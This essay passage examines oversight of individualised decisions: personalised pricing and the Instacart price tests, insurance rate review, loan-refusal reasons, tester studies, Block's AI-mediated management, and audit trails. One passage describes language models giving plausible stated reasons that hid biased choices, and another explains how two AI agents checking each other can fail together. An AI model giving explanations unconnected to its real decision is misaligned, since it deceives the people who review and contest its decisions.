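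In August 2026, after Ferguson had become its chairman, the agency published *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), which distinguishes markets where individual prices have long been customary from those where people reasonably expect one price for everybody. Ferguson said in the FTC announcement that the agency cannot ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but that firms which hide their use of personal data may be breaking the law. On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information about personalised pricing. More than two years after its first orders, the agency is still collecting the kind of pricing information that anyone could once get by visiting a shop.

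### Four hundred people with the same basket

Volunteers have learned more by shopping at the same time and comparing prices. The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative tested Instacart, a large online grocery marketplace, with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union in September 2025, and published the results in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Most participants joined a video call, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time. They selected in-store pick-up or gave the store's own address, so delivery costs couldn't explain any price difference, and then sent in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 sent usable records, covering five stores.

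About 74 percent of the items had more than one price, with the highest on average 13 percent above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. One basket in Seattle cost some people $114.34 and others $123.93. Across the tests, basket totals differed by about 7 percent.

Groundwork Collaborative calculates that this could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7 percent of a $17,424 grocery bill, if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest. Instacart said it assigned customers to prices at random, by product category and location. If it reassigned them often enough, a household would pay less in some weeks and more in others, and most of the $1,200 would cancel out.

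The tests don't show that the prices were personal, either. The researchers looked for links with age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found no meaningful ones, though they could easily have missed a small one. If basket totals have a standard deviation of around 2.5 percent, comparing two halves of a group of 193 will often miss a gap of less than about 1 percent. The tests do show that people paid unequal prices without knowing it, which is enough to make the price on one person's screen useless as a public record.

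The discounts also differed between shoppers. At one store, everybody saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so shoppers who compared only what they paid would not have noticed the difference.

Instacart stopped the tests on 22 December 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). So outside checking worked without a subpoena or access to the software, but it took hundreds of people and three organisations, whereas one person can compare two price tags.

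### Laws against personal prices

State legislators have acted without waiting for better evidence. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 bills on pricing with personal data in 2026. DLA Piper (2026) cites critics of Maryland's new law, who object that the harm it addresses has not been observed in highly competitive markets such as groceries.

Since November 2025, New York has required sellers that use a customer's personal data to set a price to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative points out that the customer still doesn't know which data the seller used or whether they raised or lowered the price. Connecticut's notice will at least use the word "increased", but neither state requires sellers to reveal what other customers paid.

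Most of the newer laws are bans. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes the state laws, and Berthiaume's *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (2026) covers the two cities.

| Place | Who or what it covers | Main rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Most sellers | Notice that an algorithm used personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| Seattle | Large grocery retailers | No use of personal data to change prices of groceries and other essentials | Began September 2026 |
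| Maryland | Large food shops, food delivery | No use of a person's data to raise the price of untaxed food | In force since October 2026 |
| New York City | All types of retailer | No different prices based on personal data | Council approved November 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers, delivery services | No customised prices based on personal data; notice for other online sellers | From July 2027 |
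| New Jersey | Groceries and household goods | No price differences based on personal data | From August 2027 |

New York State's legislature has also passed a broad ban, which the governor has until 31 December to sign. Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk* reports that California's bill passed both chambers but missed the deadline for a final vote.

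A law that only forbids higher prices is easy to get round. Suppose a shop wants one customer to pay $6 and another to pay $9. It can mark the item at $10 for everybody and send them coupons for $4 and $1. Maryland's law exempts promotional offers, so it may well permit this. New Jersey allows a discount only if the conditions are public and everyone who meets them can have it, which in effect makes grocers go back to standard categories. A shop there can take 10 percent off for veterans but can't take $4 off for somebody who hesitated at the checkout.

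Maryland's legislators also removed wording that would have covered prices set for a "group of consumers", so a shop that sorted its customers into several hundred unnamed groups could argue that it never set a price for any individual consumer.

New Jersey is the first state to let customers themselves sue over such prices, for three times their loss. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate that loss. An overcharge is the difference between what a customer paid and what they should have paid, and if every customer paid a different price, the court can't simply look up what this customer should have paid.

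### Who gains when prices differ

Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* summarises the argument for individual prices: a discount aimed at the right person brings in a customer who would not otherwise have bought. Suppose an item costs a shop $2 and three customers would pay at most $10, $7 and $4 for it. The most profitable single price is $7. The first two customers buy, the shop makes a $10 profit, and only the first customer pays less than their maximum, saving $3.

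If the shop can guess roughly what each customer would pay, it might charge them $9, $6 and $3. The third customer can now afford the item, the second saves a dollar, and the first pays $2 more. The customers' total gain is still $3, now spread over three people, and the shop makes $12. If the shop guessed perfectly and charged $10, $7 and $4, it would make $15 and the customers would gain nothing. So the same practice can be good or bad for customers, depending on how much the seller knows.

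The best field evidence looks rather like the middle case. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran a randomised pricing experiment at a recruitment website whose customers were businesses. They estimated that individual prices would increase profit by 19 percent over the best single price. More than 60 percent of customers would benefit from individual prices, but customers as a whole would lose, because those who paid more would lose more than the others gained.

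That is a reasonable case for individual prices, particularly if the winners are poorer than the losers, but they may not be. A person may be willing to pay a lot because they are rich, or because they have no car and can't get to another shop. Competition also limits how much any seller can charge, and Dubé and Misra studied only one firm. To find out whether they are among the 60 percent, a customer would need to know the single price the seller would otherwise have charged, and the seller no longer sets one.

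### Insurance rates on file

New York State's pending ban would exempt both certain insurance activities and loan pricing based on credit reports. Insurance premiums are expected to differ between customers, so regulators check whether the differences are justified.

Most American states require car insurers to file a rating plan with the state insurance department. A simple plan has a base rate and a factor for each class of driver. If the base rate is $800 and the factors are 1.5 for drivers under 25, 1.2 for a particular town and 0.9 for a clean record, the premium is:

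800 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = $1,296

State laws typically forbid insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". Rates are unfairly discriminatory when differences in price don't reflect differences in expected claims and expenses. Charging young drivers 50% more is fair in this sense if their claims cost about 50% more, which the insurance department's actuary can check against the claims for that class. States also prohibit the use of some factors, such as race, even if they are correlated with claims.

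Regulators have used this test against personalised pricing before. In the early 2010s some insurers began to adjust premiums according to how likely a customer was to shop around. Two drivers with the same expected claims would then pay different amounts, so Maryland banned the practice in 2014, and other states followed. Maryland had also rejected a plan from the insurer Allstate. The Markup and Consumer Reports analysed that plan in 2020 and concluded that it would have charged even more to the customers who already paid most. Journalists could analyse the plan years later, without Allstate's help, because the insurer had been required to file it.

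Individual scores make an insurer's rate filing much harder to review. A conventional plan with 20 factors, each with ten levels, can produce 10²⁰ different premiums, but a reviewer only has to check 200 numbers. A machine-learning model may combine thousands of small decision trees, so that being under 25 affects the premium substantially in one town and hardly at all in another. It has no single number for the effect of being under 25 that the reviewer could compare with claims data.

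The reviewer can still sort policyholders into ten groups by predicted cost and compare each group's prediction with its actual claims. Suppose the model predicts an average of $2,000 per person for the most expensive tenth, and they actually cost $2,020. The prediction looks accurate, but half the group might have cost $1,700 each and the other half $2,340, in which case the insurer overcharged the first half by $300 each. The reviewer will find this only by guessing how to divide the group, a division that filed insurance classes used to supply.

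Insurers had moved some way in this direction by the early 2020s. In a 2022 survey of 193 car insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which drafts model rules for the states, 88 percent used machine learning or were planning or exploring its use, though far fewer used it to set rates than to handle claims. Many insurers also offer policies that track a customer's braking, speed and mileage. Such a policy is better for a careful 19-year-old, and closer to the legal idea of a fair rate, than a factor of 1.5 for being young.

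Colorado has tried to test the results directly. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other traits. Life insurers have had to document and supervise these models since November 2023, and the state extended that duty to car and health insurers in October 2025. A draft rule from September 2023 would have life insurers estimate applicants' race, which they don't record, from names and addresses, then compare approvals and premiums by race after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5 percent in premiums, would have to look for the variable responsible.

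When a company says it never collected data on who belongs to a group, as Workday says about age, it is sensible to estimate membership instead. The estimates are often wrong about individuals but accurate enough for averages.

The insurance commissioners' association has concentrated on how insurers manage their models. Its model bulletin of December 2023, which about half the states have adopted, calls for each insurer to keep a written programme for governing AI. For 2026 it organised a twelve-state pilot of a questionnaire for examiners, covering how much AI an insurer uses, who supervises it, which systems carry the most risk and where their data come from. Examiners will learn a lot from this, but they will also be checking the insurer's own controls, as Power's auditors did in British hospitals, and an insurer with faultless paperwork can still overcharge a customer by $300.

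Congress took a blunter approach to individual health insurance by limiting the factors insurers can use to vary premiums. Since 2014, the only permitted factors have been age, location, tobacco use and whether the policy covers a family. These classes are deliberately crude, so that healthy people pay more than insurers expect to spend on them. Even an insurer that could predict every customer's health perfectly could not lawfully use those predictions to vary premiums between them.

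### Reasons for refusing a loan

Lenders don't file their rules for approving loans with anyone. Instead, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to give each refused applicant a right to the specific reasons. The regulation under the Act generally gives the lender 30 days to respond to an application. Telling applicants that they did not reach the lender's qualifying score is not specific enough. A sample form lists acceptable reasons, such as too little income for the amount requested.

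An applicant who receives a reason can correct a mistake, try to improve, or notice that the reason is absurd. Unlike equal-pay law, this check doesn't require comparing the applicant with someone else. Because the wording is standard, an examiner can also count how often a lender gave each reason and to whom.

With a traditional scorecard the reasons are easy to find. If an applicant gets 20 points out of 60 for existing debts, 30 out of 50 for length of credit history and 45 out of 50 for income, the debts cost 40 points and are the main reason. More complex models don't always have such an answer. Suppose a model adds 40 points only for people who have both a steady job and two years at the same address, and Dana has neither. Changing the job alone adds nothing, and neither does changing the address alone, so software that tests one factor at a time would report that neither mattered.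 Another common method, Shapley values, averages the effect of each factor over every order in which the factors could change:

Job: (0 + 40) / 2 = 20

Address: (40 + 0) / 2 = 20

This gives Dana two equal reasons, which is more sensible. But a lender could use either method, and Dana couldn't tell which.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, told lenders that they could not lawfully use a model if they were unable to give specific reasons for its decisions, however complex the model was. In 2023 it added that lenders shouldn't just choose the closest reason on the sample form. If a lender cuts somebody's credit limit because of where they shop, for example, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason.

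That guidance interprets a duty that Congress wrote into the Act, so the Bureau could withdraw the guidance but not the duty. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed to remove the other protection in its regulation, disparate impact, which is the theory behind Mobley's case against Workday. Without it, federal credit law would rely more heavily on the reasons lenders give to individuals, which are poor evidence of how they treat groups. Dana could learn that her address counted against her without ever finding out that the lender approved her neighbours.

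Language models create a different problem, because they can write a fluent, specific and polite reason for any refusal, whether or not that reason affected the decision. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias in their choices. A lender could test a reason by removing the stated problem from the file and rerunning the application, but the applicant can't.

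The duty is also weaker on price than on refusal. Someone who accepts a loan at 14 percent has not been refused anything under the Act, even if a similar borrower pays 11 percent. A separate rule requires lenders to notify borrowers when a credit report leads to materially worse terms, but not to give the detailed reasons required after a refusal.

Assessing borrowers more individually can still help them, including some who would otherwise be refused and would gain little from being told clearly why. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results from Upstart, a lender whose model used education and employment as well as credit history. In Upstart's own comparison with a traditional model, its model approved 27 percent more applicants, at average interest rates 16 percent lower.

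### Sending in test customers

An overseer who can't see a firm's categories can still test it by sending in matched pairs of customers, much as researchers test employers with matched pairs of invented applications. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman used this method for *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), studying a market where dealers had always set prices individually. They sent trained testers with the same bargaining script to Chicago-area dealerships in more than 300 paired visits. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. A buyer acting alone could not have discovered this difference, which could arise without any dealer having a written rule.

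Small differences require many pairs. If s is the standard deviation of the price difference within pairs and d is the average difference the tester wants to detect, then for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level of significance, the number of pairs is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (s / d)²

With s at $5, a tester needs 196 pairs to detect an average difference of $1. Halving the difference quadruples the number of pairs, so detecting 50 cents takes 784. Yes-or-no decisions require even more. If two equal applicants get different answers 20 percent of the time and one group's approval rate is 2 percentage points lower, detecting that gap takes about 3,900 pairs.

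Software can send 3,900 requests for a quote fairly cheaply. It can also vary many traits at random across those requests, so the tester can estimate the effect of each trait without a new set of requests for each. Testing every combination of traits is much harder, because 20 yes-or-no traits have more than a million combinations.

The law supports testing in housing more than in lending. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a tester who had received false information about available flats to sue, although she never meant to rent one. But knowingly making a false statement on a bank loan application is a federal crime, so testers of lenders mostly stop at the enquiry stage and don't see the most important decision, whether to approve the loan.

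Firms can also learn to recognise testers. In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify suspected city inspectors and show them cars that weren't there. A shop could just as easily show a suspected tester the ordinary price.

Personal history is the hardest thing for testers to fake. The tools in the FTC study can combine years of purchases, browsing and loyalty-card records into one profile. An invented customer has no such records, so a new account gets whatever the shop offers new accounts. Testers can build histories by having software browse and buy for months, but every purchase costs money, and the accounts being compared have to match in everything except the trait under test. Price checks also become part of the history, so a tester who checks the same flight ten times may look like someone who urgently needs to fly.

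The Instacart volunteers were useful because they were real customers with real histories. They could compare prices for identical eggs, and if the eggs had cost more for people with certain histories, a large enough group might have found the pattern. This comparison wouldn't work for a loan or an insurance policy, where the firm may lawfully consider much of that history. Two volunteers with different offers would also have different debts, jobs and driving records, and they couldn't tell whether either was being charged too much without knowing how much each of those should count.

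## Who answers for a decision when there is no organisation chart?

Testing a firm with matched pairs of customers can reveal that it treats people differently, but not who at the firm should explain why. Overseers have usually found that person through job titles and reporting lines, as Chicago's Board of Trade did when it suspended its chief grain inspector. Some companies now hope to replace most reporting lines with AI that passes information between people.

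### Block's attempt to replace its managers

The most explicit attempt is at Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and a board member, the venture capitalist Roelof Botha, set out the theory in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026). They start from the claim that one leader can manage between three and eight people well. A Roman legion of about 5,000 therefore needed layers, with eight soldiers under one leader, ten such groups under a centurion, and further layers above. Each layer gathered information from below and passed orders down. Giving each leader fewer people adds layers, which slows the flow of information. Dorsey and Botha think every large organisation since has faced this trade-off, and that AI removes it.

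Block's staff work remotely, so most of what they do leaves behind a message, a document, some code or a recorded meeting. Block plans for an AI system to read these records and keep a running account, open to anyone in the company, of what people are building and where they are stuck. Managers used to relay this information. Block wants to reduce its jobs to three roles. Individual contributors build and run things. A "directly responsible individual" owns a problem for a while, such as the loss of merchants in one market segment over 90 days, and can call on people from several teams. Player-coaches help colleagues improve while doing the same kind of work themselves.

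Dorsey told the interviewer in Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey* that at most about five steps separated any employee from the chief executive. The aim was two or three steps within the year and, ideally, all 6,000 employees reporting directly to Dorsey. If every leader has s direct reports, three steps are enough to reach everybody when:

s + s² + s³ ≈ 6,000

That gives each manager about 18 direct reports. With two steps the number is about 77, and with five steps it is five or six. A manager with 77 direct reports can't know much about how each of them makes decisions, except through the AI system's account.

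In February 2026 Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus jobs, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported. The business has done well since. In August Dorsey said it was developing products faster, according to Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, and third-quarter gross profit rose 22 percent to $3.24 billion. Fortune (2026) calculated that gross profit per employee would go from $1 million in 2025 to about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. That sounds like a leap in productivity, but any company that cuts 40 percent of its staff while its gross profit grows 22 percent will double this figure:

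1.22 / 0.6 ≈ 2.03

The important question is whether profit could have grown as much after such cuts without AI. The Decoder attributes the cuts to earlier overhiring, and Block had 13,000 employees in late 2023. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, denies that overstaffing was the reason.

Block's losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables rose 65.6 percent to $601.7 million in the third quarter, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). Shaju and Srivastava link the rise to growth in Block's lending, so it may be unrelated to the reorganisation. Dorsey had wanted one large round of job cuts because he thought repeated rounds destroy trust. Within weeks, Block rehired a few of the dismissed staff, according to LatestLY. In November it cut more jobs, including some in Risk Operations, according to an internal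 message that Business Insider saw and Baller Alert described in *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*.

John Cutler, who writes about product teams, objects in *Legibility and Legitimacy* that Dorsey avoids the question of power. Making a company easier to read gives more control to whoever owns the model used to read it, and employees still need a reason to accept that control. Dorsey told Sequoia to imagine a company that was "entirely legible", and suggested that board members and financial analysts, as well as staff, could put questions to its AI. That would be an improvement on a quarterly slide deck. But the company would choose the model, its instructions and the records it could see, and nobody would have to vouch for its answers.

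### Zappos and Holacracy

Other companies have tried to do without managers before. Zappos, an online shoe retailer with about 1,500 employees, began to adopt Holacracy in 2013. This system replaces departments with "circles" of people who fill defined roles, and a written constitution sets out how a circle can create or change a role. Each role has a published list of duties.

Zappos abolished bosses but wrote down much more about responsibility than most firms do. Ethan Bernstein and colleagues reported in Harvard Business Review in 2016 that the average employee there had 7.4 roles and more than 25 responsibilities. In 2015 the chief executive, Tony Hsieh, offered severance pay to anyone who didn't want to work under this system, called Holacracy. By early 2016 about 18 percent of the staff had taken a buyout, though not all of them left because of Holacracy. Zappos later brought managers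 back.

Brian Halligan, who interviewed Dorsey for Sequoia, abolished titles and organisation charts at the software company HubSpot and restored them after about nine months. Halligan thinks HubSpot lacked an intelligent system to help people decide. Such a system might well have reduced the number of meetings, but for an outsider the useful part of Holacracy was its public list of who was responsible for what.

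### Whom to ask

Dorsey and Botha trace the first organisation chart to Daniel McCallum, who drew it in the mid-1850s for the New York and Erie Railroad, where collisions were killing people. McCallum wanted the chart to establish who was responsible for what, as well as to help information travel faster. The principles of management he published at the time began with a proper division of responsibilities, and the last called for a system that would identify both errors and the people responsible for them.

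An investigator who finds a bad decision can use a chart to work out who made it, who supervised that person and who could have stopped it. A supervisor who never saw the decision may still have to explain why not. (Public bodies face the further question of who may lawfully decide at all.)

In one of Dorsey and Botha's examples, it is hard to say who answers for the decision. Block's system notices that a restaurant will soon run short of cash, puts together a short-term loan with a suitable repayment schedule, and offers it before the owner has thought of borrowing. They stress that no product manager decided to build this. Suppose the system makes the same offer to hundreds of restaurants that can't repay. A regulator could question the engineers who built the lending component, which worked as designed, or the people who maintain the model that predicted the cash flow. It could also question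 whoever was responsible for restaurants that quarter, but that person may have moved on to another problem.

Block intends somebody to answer for decisions, since Dorsey says that directly responsible individuals own the outcomes. This would help outsiders only if the company kept a dated record of who owned which problem and the owner had the power to stop the loans.

### A chart that the law requires

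British financial regulation already requires a record of this kind. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. Every senior manager must have a statement of responsibilities that sets out what that person is in charge of. Banks, insurers and some larger firms must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how these responsibilities fit together and who reports to whom. If a firm breaks the rules, regulators can act against the manager responsible for the area involved, provided they can prove that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

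Regulators have already applied the regime to a software failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. Another company in the same group had supplied the system, but in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise that supplier properly. The same reasoning could apply to a manager whose department relied on AI agents. The firm could organise the work however it liked, as long as somebody's statement covered it.

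What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when software makes ten thousand decisions a day. A manager who can neither follow nor change what the agents do could take the blame for things outside anyone's control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The government now wants to halve the regime's regulatory burden. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. The *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) from the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists statements and maps of responsibilities among the things the FCA is simplifying. A second phase needs legislation. According to Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review*, Parliament is expected to repeal the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities.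 Regulators could still require statements under their own rules, but those rules are easier to relax than an Act.

In October 2026 the regulators also proposed that firms should no longer have to formally certify about 139,000 people, mostly below senior level, as fit for their jobs. The FCA estimates that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). For some senior roles, firms would notify the FCA of an appointment instead of seeking approval. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that unsuitable people might get through.

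These October proposals mostly affect who gets a job. An investigator at a firm organised like Block would care more about the statements and maps, because they might be the only documents that connect a person with a decision. It would be a bad time to loosen those requirements, because firms are gaining a way to drop their own charts.

### One person asks, another approves

Charts and job titles also help to show which people are independent of each other. Separation of duties is an accounting control that prevents anyone from completing a transaction alone. When a buyer requests a £48,000 payment to a supplier, a finance officer in another department checks the request against the order and the delivery note before approving it. A dishonest buyer therefore needs an accomplice. Nick Leeson traded for the British bank Barings in Singapore and also ran the office that settled the trades,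 a position he used to hide his trading losses. The losses reached £827 million, and Barings collapsed in 1995.

An auditor can check part of this control without reading any invoices, by confirming that nobody is on both the list of people who may request payments and the list of people who may approve them.

Now suppose one AI agent requests payments and another approves them. The two lists still look fine, because the agents have different names and different permissions. But if a forged invoice fools the first agent 2 percent of the time, the value of the second agent depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If their errors are equally common but unrelated, a forgery gets past both of them in this share of cases:

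0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

If both agents run on the same model and read the same text, whatever fooled the first will often fool the second. Say it does so 80 percent of the time:

0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6%

That is forty times as many forgeries. The figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. Using models from different companies should help, because the disagreements that make two offices inconsistent could be useful when one model checks another.

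When two agents are meant to check each other, anyone who can edit both agents' instructions can bypass the check alone, which used to require two people to collude. The auditor therefore has to find out who controls each agent, as well as what each agent may do.

Human approval is often a weaker check in practice than it is meant to be. A finance officer may approve a hundred payments without opening any of them, whereas an agent can compare each invoice with its delivery note. A sensible firm might have agents make these comparisons and have large payments approved by someone who had no part in setting up those payments.

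### When nobody can change the answer

Naming someone as responsible for a decision is of little use if that person can't affect it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes "accountability sinks", in which complaints about a decision never reach anyone who could change it. When an airline cancels a flight, for example, a passenger argues with a gate employee who is following a policy written by managers elsewhere and has no way to pass the complaint on to them. Davies also describes how squirrels were killed at Schiphol airport by people who were following instructions.

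Accountability sinks also exist in organisations with good charts, so AI did not create the problem and restoring the chart wouldn't solve it. A standard category can be part of a sink, as when a clerk can only repeat that an applicant earns £1 too much to qualify. Sinks also have some benefits, such as preventing bribery by giving officials no power to make exceptions.

AI could make accountability sinks better or worse. If an agent can listen to a stranded passenger and has the authority to rebook the flight, the sink is gone. If it lacks that authority, it can discuss the complaint politely for hours, and no embarrassed employee is left to tell a supervisor that the policy is stupid. An overseer can find out which kind of agent a company has by submitting a complaint that ought to succeed and seeing whether anything changes.

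### Records that nobody can read

Somebody with the authority to change a decision still has to find out how it came about. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, argues that this may become impossible even if a company keeps every record. The Inca recorded information on khipus, sets of knotted cords. Hundreds survive, but the practice of reading them died out. Scholars can work out the numbers on many khipus but mostly can't tell what the numbers were counting.

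Krti Tallam, of the company KamiwazaAI, expects something similar where several models, software tools and people contribute to one outcome. A company might keep all the prompts, documents and approvals, yet nobody could later tell which of them belonged to the same decision. Tallam calls the activity that leads to one outcome an episode, and lists seven things about it that an outsider should be able to recover without relying on insiders' memories.

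In an invented example, Maria claims £6,200 from her insurer after a pipe floods her kitchen. One AI agent reads the claim, another collects documents, a model recommends refusal, a human claims handler opens the file, and a third agent writes to tell Maria that her policy excludes slow leaks.

| What must stay recoverable | What a reviewer of Maria's claim needs to know |
|---|---|
| Identity of the episode | Which of the day's thousands of logged steps concerned this claim |
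| Requester | Whom the agents were acting for |
| Authority | Who allowed them to refuse claims, and up to what amount |
| Boundaries | Which files and tools the rules let them use that day |
| Evidence | What the model used, what it could have used but didn't, and what it couldn't reach |
| Version | Which model and instructions actually ran |
| Outcome | Whether the letter was a final refusal or a request for more information |

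Suppose Maria had sent in a plumber's report of a sudden burst, but it went to the repairs department, whose files the agents had no permission to open. A log of everything the model read would look complete. The reviewer would discover the mistake only if the insurer also recorded which files the model couldn't open.

Records can fail in different ways, and Tallam wants institutions to respond differently to each. If the insurer has lost the plumber's report, the reviewer knows what is missing and can ask Maria for a copy. If the log shows that the handler had the file open for eight seconds, the evidence is ambiguous, because the handler may have approved the refusal or only glanced at it, and Maria can dispute the insurer's interpretation. In the worst case, the system ran twice under different versions, made opposite recommendations, and left nothing to connect either run with the letter,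 so the reviewer can't tell which decision to review. Tallam calls such evidence structurally unreadable and wants systems to block or restrict important actions in such cases. That works for a payment, but blocking a refusal still leaves Maria without her money, so the insurer ought to decide the claim again.

The standard is demanding, because a reviewer must be able to recover all seven items. If each survives in 95 percent of claims, independently of the others, the whole set survives in only about 70 percent:

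0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

Tallam's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often companies fall short. It also concerns one decision at a time, so even a perfect record of Maria's claim wouldn't give her another claim to compare it with.

### Audit trails

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that companies keep a single dated record of a system's life, from the choice of model through testing and release to every later change. The record would include approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, alongside the technical details, in a form that reveals tampering. A common way to reveal tampering is to give each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry invalidates the codes that follow. The researchers have also written open-source software to show that companies can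 add such a record to existing systems without much work.

In one scenario, a customer follows a bank chatbot's advice about a mortgage, and the bank's underwriters later say the product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the chatbot was running, what instructions it had, who approved its release and whether anybody had made an emergency change. At many companies, these facts are scattered across emails, configuration files and engineering tools. In another scenario, patients get late follow-up after abnormal test results, and their doctors had often used an AI assistant to draft the notes. The investigators also want to know how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits.

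An audit trail of this sort would cover some of Tallam's list well. Maria's lawyer could learn which model recommended the refusal, who approved its use and under what conditions. The trail would be less useful for her particular claim, because it might not show that the plumber's report was inaccessible or connect the handler's eight seconds with the letter. The insurer could fix much of this by giving every claim a number and having each agent attach it to everything it does, but it would have to start before the dispute. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but if Tallam is right, a regulator could have a complete set of logs and still be unable to reconstruct the decision.

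Protection against tampering also doesn't ensure that people made the original entries carefully. A manager who approves 300 changes a day without reading them will still leave 300 genuine approvals. An auditor should therefore check how long each approval took and whether that manager has ever rejected a change.

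## Can a government decide each case individually and stay lawful?

A company can usually turn a customer away for a silly reason, but a public body can't. A public body's decision is also unlawful if the law gave the power to decide to somebody else, however complete the audit trail. Administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, varies between countries, but most democracies have similar requirements. People should be able to find out the rule before they act. Officials should treat like cases alike, give reasons and record what they relied on. The person affected should be able to contest the decision with somebody who can change it.

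None of these demands strictly requires standard categories. A village official who knew all forty claimants personally could meet them all while deciding each case on its own facts. Agencies with 100,000 claimants have mostly relied on rules for classes of people, and American judges have allowed this under conditions that date back more than a century.

### One street and one city

Denver paved a street and divided the cost among the owners of the adjoining land. The owners could send in written objections, but the city gave them no hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that the owners were entitled to a hearing where they could argue their case, however briefly, and present evidence if they needed to.

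Seven years later the Court decided *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*. Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent, and a company that owned property there also wanted a hearing, but it lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in making it, and that they are protected instead by their power over the politicians responsible. He said the paving case was different because it concerned a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

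A rule tailored to each person fits neither *Londoner* nor *Bi-Metallic*, because it affects many people, each on individual grounds. Suppose Colorado used a language model to revalue 200,000 houses from photographs, repair records and complaints about noise. Owners would cite *Londoner* and ask for hearings, and the state would cite *Bi-Metallic* and reply that it had adopted one model, with one set of instructions, for everybody.

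The 40 percent rise was tolerable without hearings because every owner could see what the state had done and knew that the neighbours had the same complaint, so they could campaign against it together. The state overlooks this in its reply. If 200,000 valuations change by different amounts, some up and some down, owners have no common figure to campaign about. They would lose the hearing without getting much political protection instead. The better reading is that such valuations are individual decisions, and that an owner who objects should be able to dispute how the model weighed the facts as well as the facts themselves.

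Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American judges deciding whether an agency must provide more procedure, such as a hearing, weigh the cost against the affected person's interest and the mistakes the procedure would prevent. An agency that can afford to have every file read in full will find it harder to argue that hearing objections costs too much.

### Why judges accepted the disability grid

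Social Security, the main American benefits system, pays disability benefits only to people who can do neither their previous work nor any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. To identify that other work, officials have relied heavily on the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which the Department of Labor described more than 12,000 occupations and the strength and skill each requires. Vocational experts used to testify at hearings about which of these jobs a claimant could do, and gave different answers about similar people.

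In 1978 the agency replaced much of this testimony with a set of tables known as the grid. An official first decides whether the claimant can still do sedentary, light or medium work. The official then looks up the claimant's age, education and work experience, and the matching row gives the answer, "disabled" or "not disabled". For example, take somebody who can do only sedentary work, finished high school long ago and has skills that don't transfer to other jobs. At 49 that person generally counts as not disabled, and at 50 as disabled. (The regulations tell officials not to apply the age limits mechanically when a birthday is close.)

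Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back, lost her claim under the grid because an official found she could do light work. An appeals court thought the agency should have named particular jobs so she could dispute them. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). It held that the agency could settle once, by rule, whether jobs exist for people with a given profile, because the answer is the same for everyone who has that profile. Campbell still had a hearing about her own abilities and could argue that the grid didn't fit her.

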